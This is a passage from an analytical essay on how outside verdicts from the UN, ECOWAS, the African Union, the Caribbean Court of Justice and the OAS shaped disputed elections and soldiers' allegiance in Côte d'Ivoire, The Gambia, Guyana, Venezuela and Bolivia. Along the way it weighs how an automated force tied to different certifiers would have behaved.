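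Outside bodies reacted quickly. On 7 December ECOWAS leaders met in Abuja and heard Choi explain his findings. They endorsed the commission's result, which he had certified, recognised Ouattara as president-elect, suspended Côte d'Ivoire and told Gbagbo to yield power without delay. The Gambia was represented at the meeting by its fisheries minister.

Choi briefed the Security Council by video link from Abuja on the same day. The verbatim record, the UN Security Council's *The situation in Côte d'Ivoire* (2010), shows that Gbagbo's diplomat was still in the country's seat. Susan Rice, the American ambassador chairing the meeting, noted that his presence did not mean accepting his government as legitimate. On 8 December the Security Council cited ECOWAS's recognition of Ouattara in a statement. On 9 December the African Union, in its *Communique of the 252nd Meeting of the Peace and Security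 Council* (2010), endorsed ECOWAS's decision and suspended Côte d'Ivoire until the elected president "effectively assumes State power".

ECOWAS had relied on Choi, and the Security Council and the African Union had pointed to ECOWAS, so none of their decisions would have caught a mistake by Choi. An Ivorian officer could easily have believed that the three organisations had each examined the election and reached the same answer.

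The ECOWAS and African Union texts of early December also did not set out the soldiers' duty. They are addressed to Gbagbo and to Ivorians in general, and do not call on the army to change sides. On 17 December, European leaders called on military leaders to place themselves under Ouattara's authority, according to the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision 2011/18/CFSP* (2011). The army publicly remained with Gbagbo, who also controlled state television.

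On 24 December ECOWAS called Ouattara the legitimate president, said his status was non-negotiable, and warned that it might use "legitimate force" if Gbagbo did not leave. It told its members' defence chiefs to start planning. Four days later the presidents of Benin, Cape Verde and Sierra Leone went to Abidjan to demand that Gbagbo step down, but left without a clear result. ECOWAS never invaded. Gbagbo's officers had good reason to doubt the threat, since no foreign army was gathering on their borders.

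### Cutting off Gbagbo's money

Côte d'Ivoire shares a currency, the CFA franc, and a central bank with seven neighbours. On 23 December this monetary union's finance ministers decided that only officials appointed by the legitimate government could use the country's deposits, according to the Ghanaian news site MyJoyOnline. They cited the UN, African Union and ECOWAS decisions on Ouattara. The ministers' decision covered the account from which Gbagbo paid his soldiers, and he called it illegal.

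Gbagbo's government kept getting money because the central bank's governor, Philippe-Henri Dacoury-Tabley, an Ivorian close to Gbagbo, did not carry out the order. The region's presidents replaced him a month later, as the Mail & Guardian reported in January 2011 in *West African leaders move to starve Gbagbo of funds*. By then, Gbagbo's government had withdrawn 157 billion CFA francs (about €240 million), according to The Christian Science Monitor's *As Gbabgo seizes Central Bank assets in Ivory Coast*. Ouattara's spokesman gave a lower estimate of 100 billion (about €152 million), EUbusiness reported.

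Gbagbo responded to the governor's removal by sending soldiers and armoured trucks to the bank's Abidjan branches. The bank then closed all its offices in the country. Eight weeks after the certification, soldiers were still willing to seize a bank for Gbagbo, even though he had lost. The effect of an outside verdict also depends heavily on the person who has to apply it. Every government in the monetary union had accepted Ouattara, but one official's refusal to act kept their decision from taking effect for a month.

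### The war and Gbagbo's capture

The African Union tried mediation next. In late January it appointed a panel of five presidents, whose conclusions were to bind all the Ivorian parties. The panel confirmed Ouattara's victory, but proposed a unity government and asked the Constitutional Council to swear him in. The African Union's *Communique of the 265th Meeting of the Peace and Security Council* (2011), adopted on 10 March, endorsed the plan and promised guarantees for Gbagbo. Ouattara accepted the plan, but Gbagbo's delegation rejected it.

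People were already dying in Abidjan, where Gbagbo's forces had since February been attacking demonstrators who supported Ouattara. An armed group calling itself the invisible commando had begun to fight back in the Abobo district, and Gbagbo's side then used heavy weapons against civilians there.

According to the African Union's *Report of the Chairperson of the Commission* (2011), Ouattara created a new army by ordinance on 17 March, combining the national armed forces with the former northern rebels. This army formally included soldiers then serving Gbagbo. Fighting began in the west. At the end of the month, the new army attacked on three fronts and reached the outskirts of Abidjan within four days. In most places, Gbagbo's regular forces left before the new army arrived.

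The battle for Abidjan, which began on the evening of 31 March, was much harder. On 4 April, as Ouattara's main force attacked, UN helicopters and French troops supporting the UN mission began destroying Gbagbo's heavy weapons. They acted under a further Security Council resolution, 1975, passed on 30 March. Their targets included weapons at the presidential residence, two army camps and the state broadcaster, which changed hands during the battle. On 11 April, after more strikes, Ouattara's soldiers stormed the residence and arrested Gbagbo. The heads of the regular security forces then swore allegiance to Ouattara.

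The usual estimate is that about 3,000 people died in the crisis. Forces on both sides killed civilians. The Red Cross, UNOCI and other organisations reported massacres of hundreds of people in the west, notably in the town of Duékoué, which Ouattara's forces had attacked. By April about 800,000 people had fled their homes.

In May the Constitutional Council reversed itself and proclaimed Ouattara president, and Yao N'Dré swore him in. The Council's second ruling is no better evidence of how Ivorians voted than its first, because both times it ruled for whoever held the capital.

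It is hard to tell how much Choi's certification contributed to the army's collapse in late March. The regular soldiers who withdrew may have accepted that Gbagbo had lost the election, run short of pay, or expected to lose the war. The last explanation fits the timing best, because they had known about the certification for almost four months and left when another army approached. Certification did help Ouattara reach that point, because it brought him recognition, money and eventually foreign air strikes.

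### Jammeh's concession and reversal

Yahya Jammeh, who had ruled The Gambia since a coup in 1994, stood for re-election on 1 December 2016. The next day the electoral commission declared that Adama Barrow, the opposition's joint candidate, had won. Jammeh publicly accepted the result and congratulated Barrow. On 5 December the commission corrected an error in its count, which cut Barrow's lead from about 51,000 votes to about 19,000 but left him the winner.

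On 9 December Jammeh rejected the result. He petitioned the Supreme Court, which did not have enough judges to hear the case. So Gambian soldiers had no court ruling naming a different winner, unlike soldiers in Côte d'Ivoire, where the Constitutional Council had issued one.

No outside body needed to recount the votes in The Gambia, because the UN Security Council, ECOWAS and the African Union could point to a result from the country's own electoral commission that the loser, Yahya Jammeh, had accepted. On 12 December the African Union's Peace and Security Council rejected any attempt to reverse the outcome and asked Jammeh to stand by his concession speech.

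The army first acted in Jammeh's favour on 13 December, when soldiers took over the electoral commission. The same day, Liberia's president, Ellen Johnson Sirleaf, led an ECOWAS and UN delegation to Banjul, the capital. The takeover came too late to change the announced result, but it gave Jammeh control of the commission and its records. On 17 December ECOWAS leaders decided to attend Barrow's inauguration and to consider all necessary means to make Jammeh respect the result. In early January the army chief, Ousman Badjie, publicly pledged his loyalty to Jammeh.

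Jammeh's term was due to end on 19 January. Six days earlier, the African Union announced that it would stop recognising him as president on that date. Its *Communique* (2017) also reminded the defence and security forces of their "duty and obligation" to place themselves at the disposal of the democratically elected authorities. This was a clearer message than Ivorian soldiers had received in December 2010. It named the day Jammeh's authority would end, and it reached officers before they had to choose a side.

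Jammeh tried to create a legal basis for staying in office. He declared a state of emergency, and on 18 January parliament voted to extend his term by three months. By then troops from Senegal, Nigeria, Ghana, Togo and Mali had massed on the border, according to La Voce di New York (2017). Badjie now said that his soldiers would not fight them because the dispute was political.

### The oath in Dakar

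Barrow could not safely take office in Banjul, so on 19 January he took the oath at the Gambian embassy in Dakar, Senegal, with foreign diplomats watching. In his speech, broadcast live on Senegalese television, he called on the armed forces to be loyal to him as commander-in-chief, as BusinessLIVE's *Adama Barrow sworn into office in Senegal* (2017) reports. He also asked ECOWAS, the African Union and the UN to help enforce the result.

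The UN Security Council unanimously adopted *Resolution 2337 (2017)* a few hours later, endorsing the recognition of Barrow and repeating that Gambian forces had a duty to the elected authorities. It also supported ECOWAS's efforts to enforce the result "by political means first". An earlier draft had referred to "all necessary measures", the UN's usual phrase for permitting force, according to iNFOnews' *UN adopts resolution backing Gambia's new President Barrow*.

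The change mattered to Uruguay, Bolivia and Egypt, which insisted in the Security Council debate that they had not authorised force (*Peace consolidation in West Africa*, 2017). Uruguay pointed out that Article 53 of the UN Charter requires regional bodies to get the council's permission for enforcement action. The African Union had backed ECOWAS's readiness to use all necessary means, but this did not replace the council's permission, so ECOWAS had to rely mainly on Barrow's request for help, as a case of intervention by invitation. Barrow had been president for only a few hours, was in another country and controlled no territory, so his request carried weight only because other governments had already recognised him.

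ECOWAS troops crossed the border that evening and then halted for a last round of talks. On 20 January Badjie accepted Barrow as commander-in-chief. The same day, the African Union's Peace and Security Council asked all states to recognise Barrow (*The 654th meeting of the AU Peace and Security Council*, 2017). The presidents of Guinea and Mauritania persuaded Jammeh to leave, and he went into exile on 21 January. ECOWAS soldiers stayed to protect Barrow, apparently because the army chief's acceptance was not enough to keep him safe.

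### The two verdicts compared

| | Côte d'Ivoire | The Gambia |
|---|---|---|
| **What the verdict rested on** | The UN envoy's own check of about 20,000 tally sheets | The electoral commission's result, which the president had accepted |
| **Rival claim at home** | The Constitutional Council declared the president the winner | Parliament extended the president's term |
| **From vote to outside verdict** | 5 days, by the UN envoy | 11 days, by the African Union |
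| **From vote to the president's removal or departure** | 134 days | 51 days |
| **Force behind it** | ECOWAS's threat, without troops in place; later Ouattara's army, with UN and French air strikes | Troops from five countries, on the border before the president's term ended |
| **What the army did** | Publicly backed the president for months, then mostly withdrew | Its chief backed the president, then refused to fight |

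The UN gave its verdict in Côte d'Ivoire faster than the African Union did in The Gambia, but the UN's verdict took far longer to affect soldiers. In both countries, officers changed their behaviour when a stronger army was close. This fits the theory that officers join whoever looks likely to win, and suggests that an outside verdict persuades soldiers most when they can see who will enforce it.

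Two cases cannot show that troops were the deciding factor, however, because the countries differ in many other ways. The Gambia is small, and Senegal surrounds it except on the coast, so an invasion was plausible. Gbagbo commanded a much larger force than Jammeh, in a country that was already divided. He could also show his officers a ruling from the Constitutional Council, whereas Jammeh's officers had all heard him concede. A certifier cannot expect many losing presidents to concede first, so Côte d'Ivoire is probably the better guide to how hard it usually is to certify a winner.

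An automated force built to follow the country's highest electoral judge would have served Gbagbo in Côte d'Ivoire, and would have had no ruling to follow in The Gambia, where the court could not sit. The electoral commissions named the right winner in both countries, but armed men moved against each commission within two weeks of the vote, and in Côte d'Ivoire they arrived before it had announced a result.

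A rule that relied on the UN or the African Union would also have identified the right winner in both cases, but it would not have protected the Gambian commission. Jammeh was still the lawful president when soldiers took over the commission on 13 December, and remained so for another five weeks. An automated unit that obeyed whoever lawfully held office would have followed his orders that day, unless it also had instructions to refuse certain orders from a lawful president.

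## Why did an outside verdict settle Guyana's election but not Venezuela's?

In The Gambia an outside verdict took effect once foreign troops were on the border, but Guyana's 2020 election was settled without them. A regional court and a team of Caribbean observers helped end a five-month dispute over who had won, and the army accepted the new president the day after he took office. In neighbouring Venezuela, more than 50 governments recognised a rival president in 2019, and in 2024 the opposition published official records showing that President Nicolás Maduro had lost by a wide margin. The army stayed with Maduro both times, and he held power until American forces captured him in January 2026.

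### The false count in Region Four

Guyanese voters choose a party list, and the presidential candidate on the list with the most votes becomes president. The election of 2 March 2020 was mainly between President David Granger's coalition, which drew most of its votes from Afro-Guyanese, and the People's Progressive Party (PPP), which drew most from Indo-Guyanese. Large offshore oil discoveries had made the presidency more valuable. The EU Election Observation Mission's *Final Report* describes the vote as well managed and the tabulation as open in nine of the country's ten regions. The PPP led in those nine regions combined, so the outcome depended on Region Four, the most populous, which includes the capital, Georgetown.

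After the count, officials at each polling station fill in a statement of poll, the official record of its votes. They make more than a dozen copies, according to Guyana Times' *Never seen such transparent effort to alter an election result*, and the parties' agents receive some of them. The region's returning officer must then add up the statements in front of those agents. In Region Four, staff started reading results from a spreadsheet instead. They had read results for 20 polling stations when the process stopped again, and only three matched the agents' copies. On 5 March the returning officer, Clairmont Mingo, declared a regional result anyway. The next day four observer missions said in The Carter Center's *Joint Statement from International Observers in Guyana* (2020) that the count was still incomplete.

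Guyana's acting chief justice annulled Mingo's declaration on 11 March and ordered him to use the statements. Two days later election staff projected scans of them onto a bedsheet, but the images were blurred and cropped and nobody could check them. Mingo then declared nearly the same figures again. By then the PPP had put almost all of the region's statements online. A national recount later produced a third set of figures, which Caribbean News Service reported.

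| Region Four votes | Granger's coalition | PPP |
|---|---|---|
| Mingo's declaration, 13 March | 136,057 | 77,231 |
| The PPP's total from polling-station statements | 114,416 | 80,150 |
| National recount, June | 116,941 | 80,920 |

Mingo's figures for Region Four gave the coalition 19,116 more votes than the recount did, and the PPP 3,689 fewer. The recount put the PPP ahead nationally by 15,416 votes. With Mingo's figures, the coalition would have won by about 7,400.

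The OAS observers, led by former Jamaican prime minister Bruce Golding, withdrew on 13 March and warned that people would question the legitimacy of any government that took office on such a count (Stabroek News' *OAS observer mission pulls out of Guyana over flawed Region Four process* (2020)). They did not say who had won. Golding later compared the records for individual ballot boxes for the OAS. For one box, the polling-station statement gave the coalition 70 votes, the spreadsheet 170 and the recount 71, according to Caribbean News Service. He told the OAS Permanent Council in May that he had "never seen a more transparent effort to alter the results of an election" (NODAL's *I have never seen a more transparent effort to alter the results*).

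### The recount and the attempt to discard it

Granger asked the Caribbean Community (CARICOM), a bloc of mostly small island states, to send a team to supervise a recount, and the PPP's leader, Bharrat Jagdeo, agreed. Mia Mottley, prime minister of Barbados and CARICOM's chair, announced this on 14 March (Mottley, 2020, *Statement by Hon. Mia Amor Mottley Q.C., M.P*). A legal challenge stopped that mission, and a smaller team of three returned in May. The recount ran from 6 May to early June, with a live broadcast of the tabulation. The PPP won by 233,336 votes to 217,920.

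News Room's *CARICOM team says recount results ‘completely acceptable’* (2020) reports that the CARICOM team called the results "completely acceptable" and a proper basis for declaring a winner. The state-owned Guyana Chronicle's *CARICOM team admits only scrutinising 18% of the boxes* pointed out that the team had scrutinised only 18 per cent of the ballots. A sample of that size could reveal widespread miscounting, but watching a recount cannot show whether someone voted in a dead person's name, the kind of fraud the coalition now alleged. The better evidence for the result is that the recount came close to the polling-station statements, which officials had signed in March before anyone knew Region Four would be disputed.

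Keith Lowenfield, the chief election officer, then tried to set the recount aside. On 13 June he reported that about 60 per cent of the votes could not be validated, according to Stabroek News. Claudette Singh, the retired judge who chaired the elections commission, replied that the commission had no power to judge fraud claims and told him to report the recounted figures. Before he did, a voter, Eslyn David, went to Guyana's Court of Appeal. On 22 June the judges ruled, two to one, that the president is the candidate whose list wins more "valid" votes, although the word "valid" does not appear in the relevant article of the constitution. The next day, Lowenfield sent the commission a report that left out more than 100,000 ballots. On his new figures, the coalition kept power by one seat (Chabrol, 2020, *GDF will support democratically elected govt*).

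### A foreign court in Guyana's own legal order

The PPP appealed to the Caribbean Court of Justice (CCJ), which sits in Trinidad. Its judges come from several countries, and a regional commission appoints most of them. None of the five who heard this case, Ali v David, was Guyanese. The court was in most respects an outside body, but it was also part of Guyana's legal system. The CCJ's *Judgment Summary* (2020) explains that article 123(4) of Guyana's constitution allows parliament to choose a final court of appeal, and that parliament chose the CCJ by statute.

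The judges first had to decide whether they could hear the case. Article 177(4) makes the Court of Appeal's decision final when someone challenges a president's election over a candidate's qualifications or the meaning of the constitution. If David's case was of that kind, the CCJ had no jurisdiction. The judges unanimously decided that it was not, because no president had yet been declared and her complaint was really about the commission's conduct and the order that had set up the recount. The Court of Appeal had therefore acted without jurisdiction, so its ruling and Lowenfield's report of 23 June were both void.

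The judges also explained how to contest the votes. Officials reject spoilt ballots during the count, in front of the parties. After that, a person who alleges fraud must wait for the declaration and then bring an election petition in the High Court, with a right of appeal up to the CCJ. Only an election court could declare the recounted votes invalid.

This rule favours whoever wins the declared count, because a petition can take years. The EU observers noted that a petition from Guyana's 2015 election was still pending in 2020, and many people suspected that Lowenfield and Mingo hoped a similar delay would protect their false result. The rule is safe only if the count it protects was open, as the recount was and Mingo's two tabulations were not.

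The CCJ did not name a winner, and it declined to make further orders, although some of the lawyers pressed for them. Its judgment of 8 July left the commission with only one lawful set of figures, but Singh still had to announce the result. An allegiance rule that relied on the final court to name the president would therefore not have identified one.

### Granger leaves office

Granger had promised to respect the recount. In mid-July he said that he would accept the commission's declaration if it was "in keeping with the laws". Stabroek News' *Time to step aside* (2020) suggests that Western diplomats saw this as a new condition. On 15 July the US secretary of state, Mike Pompeo, said that the Granger government must "step aside" and announced visa restrictions on people responsible for undermining democracy in Guyana. He did not name them, and the restrictions could also apply to their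 families (Stabroek News' *US announces visa restrictions on Guyana govt officials* (2020)).

The coalition's supporters kept going to court. Guyana's High Court dismissed another challenge to the recount on 20 July. At the end of the month the Court of Appeal, which the CCJ had overruled three weeks earlier, ordered Lowenfield to base his report on the recount, according to Global Voices' *Appeal court says the answer to Guyana's election results* (2020). On 2 August Singh declared the PPP's candidate, Irfaan Ali, the winner, and Ali took the oath less than two hours later.

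Granger appointed a new army chief, Brigadier Godfrey Bess, on 1 July, during the dispute. Bess told reporters that day that the army took "legal instructions" and would support the government elected under the constitution. On 3 August he directed his troops to respect Ali as commander-in-chief, according to *GDF pledges "loyalty" to "democratically elected" government, Commander-in-Chief* (Chabrol, 2020).

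It is hard to say how much the American pressure mattered. Stewart (2021), in the law journal comment *‘Nah tek yuh mattie eye fuh see’*, argues that the United States interfered in the election, that Guyana's institutions were working, and that Granger had already said he would accept the result. She is right that the decisive ruling came a week before the visa restrictions. But she gives too little weight to two facts: senior election officials had twice produced false figures and once discarded more than 100,000 votes, and Granger kept changing what he would accept. The courts alone might have been enough, but Granger's side was still using them to delay when Pompeo acted.

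The EU Election Observation Mission's *Final Report* found that Guyana's next election, in September 2025, was peaceful and well run, though mistrust from 2020 lingered. By then, the election commission had overhauled its tabulation procedures to comply with reforms that parliament passed in 2022, according to The Carter Center (2026).

### Venezuela in 2019: recognition without an army

Maduro won a second term in May 2018, after the authorities had barred the leading opposition candidates from running. On 10 January 2019, the day he took the oath, the OAS Permanent Council voted 19 to 6, with eight abstentions, not to recognise the legitimacy of his new term.

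Juan Guaidó, the president of the National Assembly, declared himself interim president on 23 January. He relied on article 233 of the constitution. If a president-elect becomes permanently unavailable before taking office, the article puts the head of the assembly in charge and requires an election within thirty days. Guaidó argued that the 2018 vote had produced no lawful president, so the office was vacant. The opposition had won the assembly in the 2015 election, which gave him a better democratic claim than Maduro's. But article 233 lists causes such as death, resignation and abandonment of the post, and does not mention a fraudulent election. The thirty days also passed without a vote. Venezuela's Supreme Court, which Maduro's allies controlled, had been declaring the assembly's acts void for years.

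The United States recognised Guaidó the same day, and more than 50 states eventually did so. Russia, China, Cuba and Turkey continued to recognise Maduro, while Mexico, following Estrada's doctrine, declined to choose. On 9 April the OAS voted 18 to 9, with 6 abstentions, to accept the assembly's appointee, Gustavo Tarre, as Venezuela's representative. Maduro's government had already given notice in 2017 that it was leaving the organisation, and the two-year notice period ended later that month.

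Foreign recognition let Guaidó's side gain control of Citgo, the state oil company's refining business in the United States, and keep Maduro from withdrawing Venezuelan gold from the Bank of England. But in Venezuela, the defence minister, General Vladimir Padrino López, appeared with his commanders within a day of Guaidó's declaration to pledge loyalty to Maduro.

Before dawn on 30 April, Guaidó appeared near an air base in Caracas with a few dozen soldiers and called on the armed forces to join him. The head of the intelligence service broke with Maduro, but no major unit did, and the uprising was over by nightfall. American officials said Padrino and two other senior figures had agreed to change sides and then held back. None of the three confirmed it. If the officials' account is true, the three behaved like the commanders in the coordination game, and none was sure enough of the rest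 to go first.

Several things kept the officers on Maduro's side. Under Maduro and his predecessor, Hugo Chávez, generals had come to run ministries, food imports and the state oil company, and many could expect to lose their income, and perhaps their freedom, under a new government. Guaidó offered an amnesty, but he controlled no court that could honour it. Military counter-intelligence agents, with Cuban help, watched the officer corps closely, and a UN fact-finding mission later documented the torture of officers accused of plotting. American officials repeatedly said that every option was open, but no army gathered on the border. Guaidó gradually lost foreign support, and in December 2022 the opposition's own legislators voted to abolish his interim government.

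### Venezuela in 2024: the tally sheets

Guaidó had never stood for president, so in 2019 there was no count for outsiders to check, but the election of 28 July 2024 produced one. Maduro faced Edmundo González, a retired diplomat who stood because the authorities had barred the opposition's leader, María Corina Machado. The electoral council announced that Maduro had won by 51 per cent to 44. It blamed a cyberattack for the delay in its results and never released figures for individual polling stations.

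Venezuela's voting machines print a tally sheet when the polls close, and party witnesses are entitled to a copy. Each sheet carries a machine-readable code containing the same figures. The opposition had organised witnesses across the country to collect the sheets, and within days it had put scans from more than 80 per cent of the machines online. Those sheets showed González with about 67 per cent of the vote and Maduro with about 30.

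The Associated Press decoded almost 24,000 of the scans, covering 79 per cent of the machines. It counted 6.89 million votes for González and 3.13 million for Maduro, out of 10.26 million. If turnout was similar at the other machines, they would hold roughly 2.7 million more votes. Even if all of those had gone to Maduro, González would still have won by about a million.

That calculation depends on the sheets being genuine, and Maduro's officials called them forgeries. A UN panel of experts, in the country at the electoral council's invitation, examined a small sample and found that it had all the security features of original sheets. In October, the head of the Carter Center's mission showed original sheets to the OAS and said that they confirmed González's victory. The authorities could have refuted all of this by publishing their own copies, but Último Segundo's *Após captura de Maduro,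 Delcy Rodríguez toma posse na Venezuela* (2026) notes that they have never done so.

On 31 July 2024 the OAS Permanent Council voted on a resolution asking Venezuela to publish the sheets and let observers verify them. The resolution needed 18 votes, a majority of all members, but received 17, with none against, eleven abstentions and five absences. Brazil and Colombia, which were trying to mediate, abstained, and Mexico did not attend. In August the council agreed by consensus on another text calling for the results of each polling station. Neither text declared a winner.

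On 5 August Machado and González appealed to soldiers and police to stand with the voters, but the army was no more responsive than in 2019. Padrino had already pledged "absolute loyalty" to Maduro. The attorney general opened a criminal investigation into the two politicians the same day they made the appeal. The Supreme Court validated Maduro's victory on 22 August, González fled to Spain in September, and Maduro began a third term in January 2025.

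### After Maduro's capture

American forces seized Maduro in Caracas on 3 January 2026 and took him to New York to face drug charges. Machado immediately demanded that González take office as constitutional president and commander-in-chief. Within hours, the Supreme Court instead gave the presidency to Maduro's vice-president, Delcy Rodríguez. Padrino announced her as leader the next day, and President Trump said he preferred her to Machado (Realitatea's *Armata a ales-o pe fosta vicepresedinta Delcy Rodriguez noul lider al Venezuelei*). On 5 January she took the oath before her brother Jorge, the head of the National Assembly. She swore it as vice-president of "the constitutional president", Maduro (Diario y Radio Universidad Chile's *Delcy Rodríguez es investida como presidenta encargada de Venezuela*, 2026).

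Rodríguez was still acting president at the end of October 2026. Asked in May when there would be an election, she answered, "I don't know, someday" (Gamba, *Venezuela’s acting president deflects questions about elections*, 2026). Her government has been negotiating a road map with the opposition since August. On 29 October she promised elections under a "renewed" electoral authority but set no date (MercoPress, *Soy la persona adecuada*, 2026).

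The United States backs a plan in which Venezuela first renews its Supreme Court and electoral council. Rodríguez would then declare the presidency vacant, which would open a six-month period for calling an election, according to El Espectador's *Delcy Rodríguez promete elecciones en Venezuela, pero no anuncia una fecha*. Machado, who returned to the country on 25 October, wants a presidential election in 2027 and opposes holding regional elections first. Both plans lead to a new vote rather than to installing González based on the old one.

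### Explaining the difference

The outside verdict had a basis in Guyana's own law. Parliament had made the outside court the country's highest, so Bess could be loyal to the constitution without choosing between Guyanese judges and foreign ones. The ruling also reached the soldiers through a Guyanese official, Singh, who declared the winner, and Ali took the ordinary oath. In Venezuela the domestic court backed Maduro, so an officer who followed the outside verdict had to defy that court.

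Legal authority did not guarantee obedience, though. In June 2019 the CCJ upheld a no-confidence vote against Granger's government, which required an election by that September, but Granger held it in March 2020, about six months late. The CCJ also ruled in June 2019 that Granger had appointed the elections commission's chairman unconstitutionally, as JURIST's *Caribbean Court of Justice makes landmark rulings against Guyana’s government* (2019) reports. Singh took over after that ruling. A chairman whom Granger had picked alone might have accepted Lowenfield's figures, so the 2019 ruling may have mattered as much to the 2020 result as Ali v David did.

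**Published vote records** cannot explain why the outcomes differed, because Venezuela's opposition had records in 2024 that were about as convincing as Guyana's. In both countries the records let outsiders identify the true winner without trusting the electoral authority, which is most of an external certifier's job. An automated force that relied on an honest certifier would have obeyed González from the start of his term, whereas Venezuela's human soldiers knew about the records and kept obeying Maduro.

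Guyana's neighbours were close to unanimous. CARICOM, the OAS and the Commonwealth all endorsed the recount (*Secretary General urges acceptance Guyana recount results*). At the OAS in July 2020, Antigua and Barbuda's ambassador complained that four other Caribbean countries had held elections while Guyana still had no result (Sanders, 2020, *Statement by Sir Ronald Sanders*). Latin America split over Guaidó and again over how to respond to Venezuela's 2024 vote.

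An eighteenth vote for the OAS resolution in July 2024 would probably have changed little, since Maduro's government considered itself outside the OAS and the resolution only asked for documents. Agreement among neighbours may matter more when a government needs them. Venezuela claims about two thirds of Guyana's territory, and Guyana relies on CARICOM, the Commonwealth and the United States for support in that dispute, so Granger could not easily defy all of them at once. Maduro had already lost most of his Western partners and had partners elsewhere.

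Guyana's officers had far less to lose than Venezuela's generals if the incumbent was defeated. Guyana's army had some ties to President Granger, a retired brigadier, and it recruits heavily from the Afro-Guyanese community that supported him. But its officers did not run the oil industry or fear prison if he lost, and the new prime minister, Mark Phillips, was himself a former army chief (Global Voices' *Five months after the elections Guyana swears in new president* (2020)).

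This explanation fits Venezuela best, and January 2026 offers a partial test of it. Maduro was gone and the tally sheets had not changed. If only loyalty to him or fear of his police had held officers back, some might have turned to González. Instead, they backed Rodríguez, who had served in the government that gave them their positions. The test is imperfect because the Supreme Court also chose her, and the United States, which had called González president-elect in November 2024, now preferred to deal with her. An officer who wanted to follow the strongest outside power would have made the same choice as one protecting his job.

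Guyana's army also never had to prove that it would obey the court over the president. Granger never ordered it to keep him in office, and he left when Singh declared the result. Bess's talk of "legal instructions" is encouraging, but nobody knows what he would have done if ordered to seize the ballot boxes.

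## How often are outside verdicts on elections wrong, late or missing?

Outsiders named the right winner in Côte d'Ivoire and The Gambia. But a government would want to know how often such verdicts are wrong or missing, and how long they take, before basing an allegiance rule on them. There seems to be no published failure rate for naming election winners. The best evidence comes from five elections since 2017 in which outsiders had difficulty, and researchers still disagree about the one in Bolivia.

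### Bolivia's interrupted count

Evo Morales, Bolivia's president since 2006, ran for a fourth term on 20 October 2019. The constitution allowed two terms, and in 2016 the public had voted against lifting the limit, but the country's highest court let him run, ruling that term limits violated human rights. His main opponent was Carlos Mesa, a former president. Morales needed a lead of ten percentage points to avoid a run-off, which was likely to be close.

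Bolivia counts its votes twice. Staff at each polling table count the paper ballots and write the totals on a tally sheet. An operator photographs the sheet and sends the photo through a phone app for a quick preliminary count with no legal force. The paper sheet goes to a regional office for the official count. At 7:40 on election night the electoral tribunal published preliminary results from about 84 per cent of the tables, with Morales 7.87 points ahead. Updates then stopped for almost 24 hours. When they resumed, his lead was just over ten points. The official result of 25 October gave him 47.08 per cent to Mesa's 36.51, a lead of 10.57 points.

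The tribunal first said it had stopped to avoid confusion with the official count, then that it had always planned to stop at 80 per cent, and later that technical problems were the cause. Before the vote, the European Union's expert mission had told officials that a partial count could mislead people in a close race, and the officials had agreed to publish more results at midnight. Two independent quick counts put Morales's lead at 4.5 and 5.3 points. Protesters set fire to election offices in five parts of the country. The day after the vote, the OAS observers expressed "deep concern and surprise" at the change in the trend. On 23 October, before the official count had finished, they recommended a run-off because the result was so close and public trust had collapsed.

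### The audit and the general

On 30 October the government agreed to let the OAS audit the count, and both sides agreed to be bound by the findings. A team of 36 specialists worked from 1 to 9 November. Their preliminary report, *Electoral integrity analysis* (OAS, 2019), came out on 10 November.

The auditors' most serious findings concerned computers. After the interruption, someone redirected the data from 350 machines to a server that was not in any of the plans and that the monitoring company did not watch. The tribunal's head of technology admitted knowing about this server but denied ordering the change. Officials fed 1,575 tally sheets from the preliminary system directly into the official count. One person at the software supplier designed and tested the program, altered it during the election, and was able to change the database directly. The auditors concluded that they could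 not vouch for the data.

The auditors also examined 333 tally sheets from tables where Morales's party, the Movement Toward Socialism (MAS), had won 99 per cent of the vote, and from neighbouring tables. Handwriting experts found irregularities in 78 of them, including forged signatures and sheets that a MAS delegate had filled in. The auditors picked these sheets for being suspicious, so the rate of 23 per cent cannot be applied to the other 34,000 or so. A separate statistical sample included 176 sheets from Bolivians voting in Argentina, and 38 per cent of those recorded more votes than voters. The EU mission ran its own limited check and found 105 tables where every vote went to Morales. It thought that some of these reflected communities that vote as a bloc, but that others were anomalous compared with neighbouring tables. It also found sheets that officials had not annulled, although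 Bolivian law required it.

The auditors thought it possible that Morales had come first, but statistically unlikely that he had led by ten points. They did not say that Mesa had won, and the OAS's Secretary General called for a new election.

Morales agreed to a new election that morning. Police officers had mutinied in several cities on 8 November, and the next day the army had announced that it would not confront protesters, according to AS/COA's *Timeline*. Within hours of Morales's concession, General Williams Kaliman, the head of the armed forces, publicly asked him to resign so that peace could return. PBS's *Under pressure, Bolivian president calls for new elections* (2019) quotes Kaliman giving the "situation of internal conflict" as his reason. Morales resigned at about five that afternoon and flew to Mexico the next day.

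The general had gone further than the auditors, who wanted a new vote and had just been promised one. His call came on the same day as their report, but the report may not have prompted it, because the security forces had begun to turn against the president two days earlier. The report probably made it harder for any officer to argue for defending the president.

It also did not settle who should govern next. The vice-president and the first two people in line after him resigned as well. On 12 November Jeanine Áñez, an opposition senator and second vice-president of the Senate, took office with the support of the Constitutional Court. MAS argued that the legislature had never accepted Morales's resignation, so he was still president. The Inter-American Commission on Human Rights counted 25 deaths in the unrest.

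### Did the late votes show fraud?

The claim that Morales had probably missed the ten-point mark rested on the order in which votes came in. In the last 5 per cent of the count, he took 60.5 per cent of the votes and Mesa 23.8, which raised his lead from about nine points to just over ten. The auditors called the pattern "highly unusual", and their final report in December described a massive surge that nobody could explain.

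Idrobo, Kronick and Rodríguez (2022), in *Do shifts in late-counted votes signal fraud?*, explained most of the late shift towards Morales. Bolivia chooses the staff of each polling table by lot from that table's own voters. Where voters have little schooling, the staff usually do too, and they take longer to count ballots and fill in a complicated form. Those voters also tended to support Morales, so his tables reported later. Short delays were enough to matter, because more than 97 per cent of the sheets arrived between 4:30 and 9 p.m. At the busiest moment, a ten-minute delay moved a table from the 36th percentile of the queue to the 46th.

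The sheets did not always enter the count in the order they arrived, either. Checkers at a central office compared each photograph with the typed totals, picking sheets at random from those waiting. While they kept pace, they checked sheets in order of arrival. They stopped at 8:07 p.m. and resumed the next morning with a large pile, which they checked in random order. The mix of votes could therefore change abruptly after the pause without anyone cheating.

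Nothing in the system would produce the jump at 95 per cent, which Idrobo and colleagues traced to errors in the observers' method and computer code. Late votes often differ from early ones in other countries too. In Brazil in 2018, Fernando Haddad won 27 per cent of the first 93 per cent of votes counted and more than 43 per cent of the rest. The three researchers say they have not shown there was no fraud in Bolivia, only that fraud is not needed to explain the trend in the votes.

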